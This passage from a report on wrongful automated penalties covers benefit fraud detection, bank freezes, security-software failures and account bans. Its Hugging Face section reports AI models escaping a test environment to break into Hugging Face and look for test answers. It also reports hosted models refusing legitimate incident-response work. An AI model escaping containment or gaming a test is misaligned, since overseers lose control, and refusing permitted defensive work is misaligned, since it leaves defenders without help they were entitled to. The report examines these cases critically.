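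A small mistake could lead the tax office to demand a parent's whole allowance back, not just the part in doubt. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not document a payment of €300, the debt was €10,000. The highest Dutch administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The 2024 inquiry found that the administrative courts had known how devastating the results were and had failed to protect people. It also found that the law had removed the distinction between fraud and error. An earlier inquiry by the House of Representatives, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), had established that an innocent administrative error could be enough to start a fraud investigation, as the Associated Press reported.

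Under such a rule, a more accurate model would not have helped much. If it had flagged only applications with genuine mistakes, every flag would have been correct by the tax office's standard, and the office would still have ruined families over missing receipts. Changing the threshold changes how many people receive the penalty but leaves it out of proportion to the offence.

Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose debt rose from €30,000 to €170,000 as they fell behind, and whose two daughters went into care. Dutch News put the number of children removed from affected families at over 1,600 in one article and 3,104 in another. Neither total shows how many of those children would have stayed at home without the affair.

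The inquiry blamed all three branches of government. It also found that agencies had to justify their spending with business cases that counted the money they would recover. This supports the earlier argument about incentives, because the requirement gave agencies a reason to look for fraud even where there was none.

#### Compensation and the opposite error

The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of ministerial answers to the Dutch lower house, reports that by the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 people as victims and paid them just over €1.7 billion in basic compensation. Every recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The redress operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, about four times the basic compensation.

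Deciding who was a victim also led to errors. A quick first test turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, a third of all recognised victims. Delay was even more common. Judges ordered the redress agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set deadline, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as a home or a business. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the minister in charge, reported more than 20,000 applications by June 2026 and forecast about 26,000. In October the government confirmed that its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 was under pressure (Tweede Kamer's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026)). The bill may also grow, because on November 25, 2026,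 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with the government eight days later in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

The redress scheme may also have compensated parents who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that there were at least 20,000 of them, as summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The scheme recognised many parents as victims because the tax office had apparently stopped their allowance without first writing to them. Officials had a log suggesting that the letters were sent, and government auditors later found the log reliable, but ministers had kept it out of the assessments. If NRC is right, the state paid at least €600 million to people who were not entitled to it.

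The minister called this account incorrect and incomplete. She replied that the log proves only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent responded. A parent could also count as a victim on several grounds, and the files do not record which ones were decisive. Only a complete reassessment could settle the number, and she refused to put parents through one, so the figure of 20,000 remains unproven. Nobody disputes that the government chose to believe parents when the records were in doubt. It had once demanded perfect paperwork from them, but now it preferred paying too many people to turning away another victim.

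### Child benefit and the missing return journeys

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally lose it if they move abroad. To find those who had left without telling it, HMRC used travel records from the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office took a random sample of 200,000 claimants and picked out those who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. HMRC knew the records were incomplete. Before it contacted anyone, experienced staff checked payroll data and removed the 12% of matches who clearly still had a job in the UK. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of those claimants ineligible.

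For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC dropped the initial payroll check because experienced staff were not yet available and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. It made the decision at a working-level meeting, with no senior official in charge of the project and no formal risk assessment. The travel data also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, it investigated some parents over absences that had ended before their child was born.

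HMRC stopped each family's money on the day it opened the enquiry, then asked for proof of residence. People travelling to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

The travel records covered flights and listed people who had booked, whether or not they boarded. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others flew out and came home by ferry or train. Some residents of Northern Ireland flew from Belfast and returned through Dublin, crossing a land border where nobody recorded them. Of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland, 744 (90%) were eligible.

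A different threshold would have helped little, as with Discord's chessboards. Someone whose return journey is missing from the records looks the same as someone who has emigrated, and their apparent absence gets longer every day. The payroll check worked because it added a different kind of evidence.

HMRC told its auditor that it had not automated any decisions and that staff had made each suspension by hand. At the peak, they opened 5,240 enquiries in a week. Without payroll data, the person approving a suspension had little evidence beyond the record that had raised the suspicion.

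The final count took nine months to settle. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave Parliament these figures for the 23,800 enquiries.

| | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

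In November, nine in ten suspensions appeared to have been wrong, because eligible families had good reason to answer quickly and HMRC could restore many of their payments using payroll data, while people who had emigrated answered slowly or not at all. The Detail at one point reported more than 17,000 wrongful suspensions. By July 27, 2026, the figure was about 14,400, or 61% of closed cases, with around 100 cases still open.

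Even the final figure contains errors in both directions. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably allowed some ineligible claimants through. It also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have missed the letter. The number found ineligible fell by about 300 between February and July as claimants had their cases reconsidered.

The 14,400 families are only about 0.2% of those receiving child benefit. HMRC had reasoned beforehand that the eligible claimants affected would be a small proportion of all recipients and would face a small administrative burden. It was right about the proportion, but precision could still be only 39% because few families emigrate without telling anyone.

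HMRC backdated the payments it restored and completed 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC cited the low level of complaints and compensation as evidence of how claimants had fared, but claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and many may not have tried.

When HMRC resumed in March 2026, it restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail records, excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland, and gave people a month to respond before stopping payments. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, nearly half of which concerned ineligible claimants. That looks better than 39%, but the first rollout showed that the cases that close first can be a poor guide to the rest.

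### How a bank alert becomes a freeze

Banks also run software that scores how suspicious payments and accounts look. If a bank thinks a thief is using an account, it can call the customer and ask, but if it suspects the customer of handling criminal money, it may be unable to tell them why it acted.

An alert normally goes to an analyst, who closes it or investigates further. In the UK, a bank risks prosecution under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 if it moves money it suspects is criminal without first reporting the suspicion and getting consent. The National Crime Agency has seven working days to refuse consent. A refusal blocks the money for another 31 days, and a court can extend the block for months. Telling the customer about the report can be a crime, known as tipping off. US law also forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported them.

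Secrecy is meant to keep launderers from learning of a report and then moving other money or destroying evidence. It also removes the quickest way to correct a mistake. The bank can ask routine questions about where a deposit came from, but a customer who doesn't know what the bank suspects may not think to mention the sale of a car.

There are almost no reliable figures on the precision of these alerts. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking lobby, surveyed a group of large banks. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, so roughly 4% of alerts led to a report. This doesn't measure precision, because an analyst can wrongly dismiss an alert and a reported customer can be innocent. Most alerts also don't lead to frozen money. The banks had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful, and the figures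 predate most of the current software.

During the pandemic, Bank of America issued the prepaid cards on which a dozen US states paid unemployment and other benefits. The law required the bank to investigate when a cardholder reported a theft from the card. In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the bank had instead begun relying on an automated filter with a simple set of warning signs. If the filter flagged a claim, the bank rejected it and froze the card. People who reported that a thief had taken some of their benefits could lose access to the rest.

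The bureau fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it another $125 million. Both also required it to compensate cardholders. The legal fault was skipping the investigation, so the regulators did not have to establish what share of the freezes were wrong. The case is therefore good evidence that the procedure was bad, but it provides little evidence of the filter's error rate.

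Account closures are even harder to assess, because a bank can end a contract without accusing the customer of anything. For contracts made from April 28, 2026, new UK rules require 90 days' notice and a specific explanation, with exceptions for suspected crime. Those exceptions cover many of the customers whom a fraud or laundering detector would flag. In the United States, the Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to certain lawful industries, including firearms and oil exploration. Those policies applied to whole industries, so they are little help in estimating how often detectors wrongly flag honest customers.

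### The case for stopping the money first

Enforcers have serious reasons to freeze money before they are sure. HMRC estimates that fraud and error cost it £270 million a year in child benefit, or 2% of child benefit payments. The first rollout protected about £60 million despite its failures, and the auditor urged HMRC not to be deterred from trying new methods.

The clearest example of the opposite error, checking too little, comes from the same Michigan unemployment agency that had accused thousands of people without evidence. In April 2020, as claims surged, its leaders explained to the governor's office the trade-off between paying quickly and avoiding overpayment. The state's auditor later estimated that the agency had overpaid $3.9 billion in pandemic benefits, according to WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). An overpayment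 is not necessarily fraud, and the total does not account for the value of paying jobless people quickly in a pandemic.

Banks face heavier punishment for missing financial crime than for freezing legitimate customers' money. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to failures in its controls against money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion, more than 13 times the fines on Bank of America. British banks must also refund up to £85,000 to most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. A transfer can leave an account in seconds, and the bank may never recover the money once it has passed through several other accounts.

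That urgency depends on how much money can leave during a delay. A bank that waits four weeks before stopping a suspicious transfer of £50,000 will probably lose all of it, but child benefit is paid in small regular amounts. At the 2026 rates of £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for the next, four more weeks of payments cost £108 for a family with one child and £180 for a family with two. If HMRC had given all 9,300 ineligible families four weeks' notice, it would have paid out roughly £1 million to £1.7 million more, compared with savings of £60 million, and could have recovered some of the extra money. Many of the 14,400 eligible families could then have answered the letter without losing a payment.

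### Proof, timing and repair

The four cases differ in what the accused had to prove and how much a later correction could restore.

| Case | What the person had to show | Did the penalty come before an adequate review? | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | That a computer's inference was wrong, often within ten days | Yes, and many cases had no human review | Money for some, up to a decade later |
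| Dutch childcare benefits | Documents for every cost | Yes, and courts then upheld the debts | Money in part, but not lost homes or years apart from children |
| UK child benefit | Residence in the UK, using tickets, bank statements and letters from a school and doctor | Yes, payments stopped when the enquiry opened | Mostly, within about two months for the majority |
| Bank of America | That a reported theft was genuine | Yes, the filter replaced the investigation | Money, after regulators intervened |

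All four put the burden of proof on the person with less access to the evidence. Michigan could have asked employers for weekly wages, and HMRC had payroll records on its own computers. The agencies saved work by asking claimants instead, but then treated a failure to reply as evidence of guilt.

It also made the detector look better than it was. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, 600 of them innocent, and a tenth of the innocent never reply because they have moved or cannot face the form. If all 400 guilty people also fail to prove their innocence, the agency will record 460 correct flags. The detector's apparent precision is then 46% instead of 40%, and the extra six points come entirely from innocent people who have lost their money. A harder form would make more innocent people give up, and if half of them did, the same detector would appear to be right 70% of the time.

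## Incident reports of defences that harmed their hosts

When security software disables the computers it protects, users notice within minutes, whereas wrongly stopped benefits can go unnoticed for years. The company responsible for the software then often publishes a *post-mortem*, a technical account of what failed and why. Engineers can inspect the code, read the logs and usually reproduce the failure, so a post-mortem can establish in detail how it happened.

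An incident report, like an official inquiry, cannot establish how often such failures happen. Companies seldom write about the thousands of updates that went right or the bad ones that testing caught, so published incidents can make both the software and its safeguards look worse than they are. The company at fault also usually writes the report. This matters little for its account of the mechanism, which outsiders with a copy of the software can often check, but it matters more for its account of how careful it was.

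### Why the damage can be so large

Much security software runs partly in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, so that it can monitor every other program and is hard for malicious software to disable. A crash in the kernel stops the whole machine, while a crash in an ordinary program stops only that program.

Vendors may also send out new detection rules several times a day, because malicious software spreads fast, and few customers test each update first. The software then acts on those rules before anyone reviews the case, since a virus could do its damage during the wait. Each of these choices is sensible by itself, but together they let one mistake reach every similar machine at almost the same time. An organisation with 10,000 computers could cope if a faulty detector disabled about 27 a day over a year, but it could not repair all of them in a morning.

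### McAfee's missing Windows file

On April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update with a definition for W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the definition also matched svchost.exe, a genuine file that Windows uses to run its background services. McAfee's software removed the file, and many of the computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly.

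The detector confused two similar things, producing a false positive in the ordinary sense. A virus that tampers with a system file can leave behind a file that closely resembles the original, much as some microbes resemble the body's own cells.

McAfee conceded in a document for customers, which Ed Bott reported on for ZDNet, that staff had skipped the usual peer review and that the test machines had not included Windows XP Service Pack 3 with the current version of the scanner. Windows XP was still the most widely used version of Windows, and a single test machine with that configuration would probably have exposed the mistake.

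McAfee estimated that the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business accounts. The Associated Press reported that the update crashed 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's medical school, and that some hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot batteries combine a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar detects, and launchers for interceptor missiles. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

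A British board of inquiry found in 2004 that the criteria for this kind of missile were very broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world and not just the threat from Iraq. The battery had also sent the plane an electronic request to identify itself and got no answer. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

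Soldiers made the final decision to fire. They had about a minute, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. A real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for them. The board concluded that if the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the computer had classified the plane as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers readied but did not intend to fire, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired the missiles by itself.

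The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, identified a base-rate problem in its 2005 report. The Army had designed Patriot to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriot had only nine engagements with enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile.

On these figures, Patriot shot down about one friendly plane per 20,000 flights, and nine of its 11 targets were real missiles, a precision of 82%. The risk was higher for planes that flew near a battery, since many flights never came within range. Comparable error rates would be largely acceptable on a platform that removes posts, but they are intolerable when each false positive can kill a crew.

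### Two software faults that were not misjudgements

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file of new detection rules that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The crashes were not caused by a false positive, in which security software flags something harmless as an attack.

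The company's root cause analysis, published that August, traces the crash to a mismatch between the new rules and the software on customers' machines. The rules were for detecting the misuse of named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. Their format had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the software did not need a 21st value until one of the new rules checked for it. When the software tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have and crashed.

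CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, so when it crashed, Windows crashed too. It also loaded early in the startup process, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. The program that CrowdStrike used to check new rules before release also wrongly assumed that there would be 21 values, so it passed the file. Appeals that go through the same automated process as the original decision can miss errors for the same reason.

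Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. It uses a model to score how likely each visit is to come from a bot. The model reads its list of features from a file that Cloudflare rebuilt every five minutes. According to the company's post-mortem, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The file then exceeded the traffic-handling software's limit of 200 features, and the software crashed. Many websites showed error pages for about three hours.

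At first only part of the database had the change, so good and bad files alternated and the service kept recovering and failing, which led staff to suspect an attack. Cloudflare's older traffic software, which some customers still used, did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Low scores indicate bots, so customers' anti-bot rules blocked real people, and from outside the fault looked just like an overly strict detector.

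Misjudgements and software faults need different remedies. CrowdStrike's software needed a check that the number of values matched the number of fields, which the company has since added. As with Discord's bug, changing the threshold would not have helped. McAfee's scanner correctly applied a mistaken definition, so better-written code would not have protected the company's customers.

Designers also have to decide what a system should do when a software fault stops its detector from working. Cloudflare could have let traffic through without bot scores, and for most websites an hour with more bots is much better than an hour offline. But if a defence always lets traffic through when it crashes, an attacker who learns how to crash it can get in, so this approach makes much more sense for a filter against nuisance bots than for the login check on a bank account.

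### The Hugging Face investigation

A defence can also do harm by refusing to help people fighting an attack. From July 9 to 13, 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, and spread through several of its internal clusters. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm. Staff then wanted AI models to work through a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, reconstruct the sequence, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

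Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models hosted by their makers. The work involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' guardrails blocked. Hugging Face said these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a later Hugging Face report, which said that the models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work". Some of the work evidently got through, but a partial reconstruction of the attack can miss the step at which the attacker stole a key. Fable passed flagged cybersecurity requests to an Opus model, but this probably helped little because Opus also refused requests.

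The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on their own computers, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days.

Both a weak detector and a strict threshold seem to have contributed to the refusals. A list of attack commands reads the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it, so the text alone is poor evidence of who is asking. Anthropic had also given Fable a wide safety margin, deliberately blocking requests "that we know are likely benign", according to its statement quoted by The Stack. Letting users explain their purpose would not be enough to fix this, because attackers lie. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) notes that in recent breaches attackers had tricked models into treating their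 work as legitimate defence.

#### How much harm the refusals did

There is less evidence of harm than the publicity suggests. Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty* that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response, but the company's first disclosure mentions no delay and emphasises how fast the analysis was. The disclosure also doesn't say how many requests were blocked, so the case shows how a guardrail can obstruct an investigation but not how often this happens. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a second case, in which Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused another team's defensive security requests. Hugging Face's experience was therefore not unique, but two cases are not enough to estimate how often guardrails obstruct defensive work.

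The harm could easily be greater at other organisations. Bianco, of the security research group Cisco Talos, points out that Hugging Face could change models in the middle of an incident because its business is hosting open-weight models. Most organisations have neither the hardware nor the expertise to do this, so if their hosted model refuses, their analysts have to do the work by hand.

Critics used the case to argue that guardrails restrict defenders but not attackers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. His argument is a version of the earlier point that a block prevents little harm if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

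The case supports that argument less directly than it first seemed to. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills with their refusals reduced and its usual classifiers switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The attacker had no guardrails because its developer had removed them for an experiment, not because a criminal had downloaded an unrestricted model. Criminals can still download GLM-5.2, but its ability to analyse an attack does not prove that it could carry one out, and the value of a guardrail depends on how much it reduces an attacker's abilities.

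Hugging Face said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a suitable model of their own ready before an incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He said that a company under attack can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or getting its account flagged. An account ban at that moment would do far more damage than a refusal. The risk is real even though Delangue has a commercial interest in open models.

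#### How the providers responded

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models, and encouraged others to apply. When reporters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI referred them to its blog post and Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to AsiaOne.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out plans for wider access without mentioning Hugging Face. Anthropic reasoned that a model is most dangerous when users can steer it directly, and much less dangerous when they receive only a specific product, such as a software patch. A tool that only writes patches would not have analysed Hugging Face's log. But Anthropic also planned to relax its safeguards for vetted defenders, and it now lists incident response and malware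 analysis among the work its verified users can do.

Approval helps only if a team has it before an incident. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, warns that "an exception process is not a fallback" and recommends testing an open-weight model in advance. Lee helped write a post-mortem of the incident and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for that reason, but the attack lasted about four days, which leaves little time to apply for an exemption. Bianco suggests that security teams also track how often their models refuse. A team could do this easily by running the log of an old incident through its usual model.

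Hugging Face deliberately over-reacted in part of its response. According to SANS, it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because leftover test code looked the same as *rootkits*, hidden programs that keep an intruder in control. Some of those machines may well have been sound. Unlike a banned user's photographs, a server can be fully restored from a clean copy, so the smoke detector argument applied here. The company's alarms had earlier under-reacted, because each of the attacker's first probes looked too minor to bring to anyone's attention.

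### Which safeguards would have helped

The mechanisms make it possible to judge whether a given safeguard would have prevented each failure, although nobody can rerun the events to check.

| Case | Staged release | Protected list | Quick rollback | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | Yes, with the right machines in the first group | Yes | Only for machines still online | Probably |
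| Patriot | No | In use, but it failed | No | Failed for the Tornado |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | No | Only for machines that had not crashed | No |
| Cloudflare | Yes | No | Yes, once staff found the cause | No |
| Hugging Face | Unlikely | Yes, a list of verified defenders | No | Possibly, if it was fast |

#### Staged release

A vendor using *staged release* sends an update to a small group of machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike did this for new versions of its program but sent detection rules to everyone at once, so even customers who had chosen to stay on an older version received the faulty file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. If it had sent the file to only 1% of machines and watched them for those 78 minutes, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

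The first group of machines to receive an update has to be large and varied enough to reveal a fault. A fault that affects one machine in 200 would go undetected in a random group of 100 about 61% of the time, but in a group of 1,000 less than 1% of the time. CrowdStrike's fault would have shown up in almost any group of Windows machines, while McAfee's would have shown up only in a group that included machines running a particular version of Windows.

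The main objection to staging is that it delays protection for the machines that don't get the update first. Suppose a vendor protects a million machines and sends 1,000 updates a year, one of which disables every machine it reaches. Trying each update on 1% of the machines for an hour first would spare 990,000 machines a year. If an infection is as bad as a disabled machine, staging is worthwhile unless each hour's delay allows more than 990 extra infections on average. For an urgent update, the vendor could shorten the wait, since a crash like CrowdStrike's appears almost immediately.

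Cloudflare had another outage 17 days after the first, while changing its web firewall to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. It released the first change gradually, but then switched off an internal testing tool using a system that reaches all its servers within seconds. This triggered an old bug, and about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles failed for 25 minutes. A company that releases most changes gradually is still at risk from those it considers too small or too urgent to release that way.

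#### Protected lists

After its 2010 failure, McAfee promised to check detections against a large list of critical system files. Such a list has to identify each file by its exact contents, usually through a *hash*, a short code calculated from those contents. If the list used only names, a virus named svchost.exe could escape removal. The vendor therefore has to update the list whenever Microsoft changes a file, and any file left off the list is unprotected.

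Patriot batteries use identification signals as a protected list for aircraft. If the list is incomplete or a signal fails, a friendly plane can look like a threat, as the Tornado did when it sent no reply. Agencies similarly treated an unanswered letter as evidence of fraud. A protected list is useful for clearing the innocent, but a system should not treat everyone missing from it as guilty.

#### Rollback

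McAfee withdrew its update within hours and CrowdStrike within 78 minutes, but neither company could easily fix the machines it had already disabled, because a computer that cannot start or connect to a network cannot download a correction. Staff had to repair many CrowdStrike customers' machines by hand, often after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. The number of Windows machines online with CrowdStrike's software took about ten days to return to 99% of its usual level.

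A machine therefore must be able to undo an update without help, for example by returning to the previous file after two failed starts. Microsoft has since added a feature to Windows that can fetch a repair when the computer cannot start normally. Cloudflare had an easier task because it could still reach its servers. It spent most of its three-hour outage finding the cause, then restored most traffic within minutes by replacing the file with an older one.

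#### Human confirmation

Asking a person for approval might have stopped McAfee's crash, but not CrowdStrike's, because CrowdStrike's software never proposed an action that anyone could have rejected. In McAfee's case, an ordinary user may not know what svchost.exe does, but an administrator who saw the same Windows file flagged on hundreds of machines at once would have had good reason to suspect the detector. A pause before a severe action also protects against deliberate false alarms, since attackers can provoke automated defences into locking out legitimate users.

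The Tornado's crew died even though people had to approve the shot. Those people had a minute to decide and almost no information beyond the computer's classification. Staff at the UK tax authority had far more time when they approved benefit suspensions, but they also lacked information because they did not have payroll data. For confirmation to work, the person needs information that the detector did not use and enough time to consider it. When the threat leaves no time, as with an incoming missile, that information has to be available before the alarm sounds.

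## Who bears the cost

When an innocent person loses an account or a payment, the enforcer's records usually show when the penalty began and perhaps when it ended, but not what the person lost in between. That loss is harder to measure than a crashed server's downtime, which the owner can work out from the logs.

### Kinds of loss

| Loss | A way to measure it | What usually goes uncounted |
|---|---|---|
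| Income | Sales before and after the ban, compared with those of similar businesses | Customers who never return, and businesses that close |
| Access to money | The amount withheld and the number of days, plus late fees and interest | Missed rent, and loans from relatives |
| Records and contacts | The number of files and contacts lost, or what their owner would pay to get them back | Photographs with no other copy |
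| Reputation | Lost clients and jobs | What acquaintances believe but never mention |
| Time | Hours spent on appeals, valued at the person's wage | The hours of people who gave up |
| Speech withheld afterwards | Posts before and after a wrongful penalty, compared with those of similar users | Posts that nobody wrote |

Withheld money is the easiest loss to measure because the bank or agency knows the amount and the dates. But a family's debts can grow far beyond the original sum, as they did in the Dutch childcare affair.

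Lost income is harder to assess. Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. A week later it rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another review, as Constantin recounts. Some of a banned business's customers will go to its competitors, so the economy loses less than the owners do.

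Users also lose things that have no market price. Jasmine Ault lost 20 years of personal data and contacts when Meta disabled her accounts, and she could reach only chatbots when she tried to get them back, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*.

Speech that people withhold after a wrongful penalty is the hardest loss to see. A platform could measure it by comparing users whose harmless posts scored just above the threshold for enforcement with users whose harmless posts scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the penalty, so the penalty probably caused any later difference in what they post. Outsiders can't make this comparison without the scores.

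### Mistakes that the error statistics miss

Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in August 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google closed his account and reported him. He lost his email, his contacts, the photographs of his son's first years and, because Google was also his phone company, his number. The police searched his account and concluded he had committed no crime. Google refused to restore the account even after he sent it the police report.

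Google would probably not count this as a mistake in its statistics. The company stood by its decision, so a re-review under the same rules would uphold it, and the appeal records would show one more rejection. The software also had a serious purpose, because it looks for uncatalogued abuse images, which can lead the police to a child who is still being abused.

Athenia Rodney's case is hard to classify for a different reason. She runs JuneteenthNY, which organises a large annual event in Brooklyn celebrating the end of slavery in the United States. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. According to Constantin, hackers had seized the accounts. If the hackers posted such material, Meta's detector may have classified the posts correctly while Meta penalised the wrong person. A reviewer who looked only at the posts would then mark the ban as correct.

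According to FACT's *First Amendment Friday* (2026), a newsletter from a group of New York arts campaigners, the organisation lost access to the accounts it used to coordinate vendors and volunteers, sell tickets, raise money and send safety updates. The worst disruptions came in the weeks before the festival. Rodney reached the organisation's business tools through her personal profile, so a restriction on that profile locked her out of them too. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but none of this worked until the New York Times intervened.

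Some appeals give people no chance to address the accusation. FOX 9's *Facebook bans Minnesota radio exec after AI flags news posts* quotes a man named Glaser, whom Facebook suspended for alleged child exploitation over what he says were news posts. His appeal consisted of a face scan, which could only confirm his identity.

These stories show what a ban can do, but they are poor evidence about Meta's newest software. A Meta spokesman said older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. News coverage also tends to feature articulate people with businesses or public roles, and is much less likely to include someone who quietly lost the only pictures of a dead parent.

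### What surveys of users can show

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason. Those who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again. This suggests that unexplained removals drive some people away, though people who read rules may also already be more committed. The survey asked about intentions, so we can't tell from it what users went on to post.

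*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) found that political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals than others. Conservatives often described posts that platforms had classed as offensive or as misinformation. Transgender participants often described posts removed as adult content even though the posts followed the rules, and Black participants described posts about racism. Two groups could therefore have the same number of removals but very different numbers of mistaken ones.

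Self-selection can distort such surveys badly. Suppose a platform wrongly bans one user in 200. If half of those users answer a survey about bans, but only 1% of everyone else does, a fifth of the respondents will be wrongly banned users, 40 times the true rate. A survey advertised on the platform undercounts wrongful bans because it cannot reach people who have lost their accounts.

Petitions and complaints are even weaker evidence. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let people review appeals, but a signature does not show that the signer lost an account, or lost it wrongly. WRTV's *Indy restaurant owner says Meta wrongfully accused her of child exploitation* found similar accusations in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from users around the world. The Daily Wire's *This Mom’s Last Post Was a Family Walk* cites a local station's report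 of 77 complaints to NBC stations in six months, 17 of them (22%) about child exploitation. The true share of wrongful bans for child exploitation may be much lower, since people facing the worst accusation have the most reason to call a television station.

*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relies on teenagers answering honestly, and teachers can accuse students without using a detector. To find out whether detectors treat groups differently, researchers have to test them on texts whose origin is known.

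### Dialect and hate-speech detection

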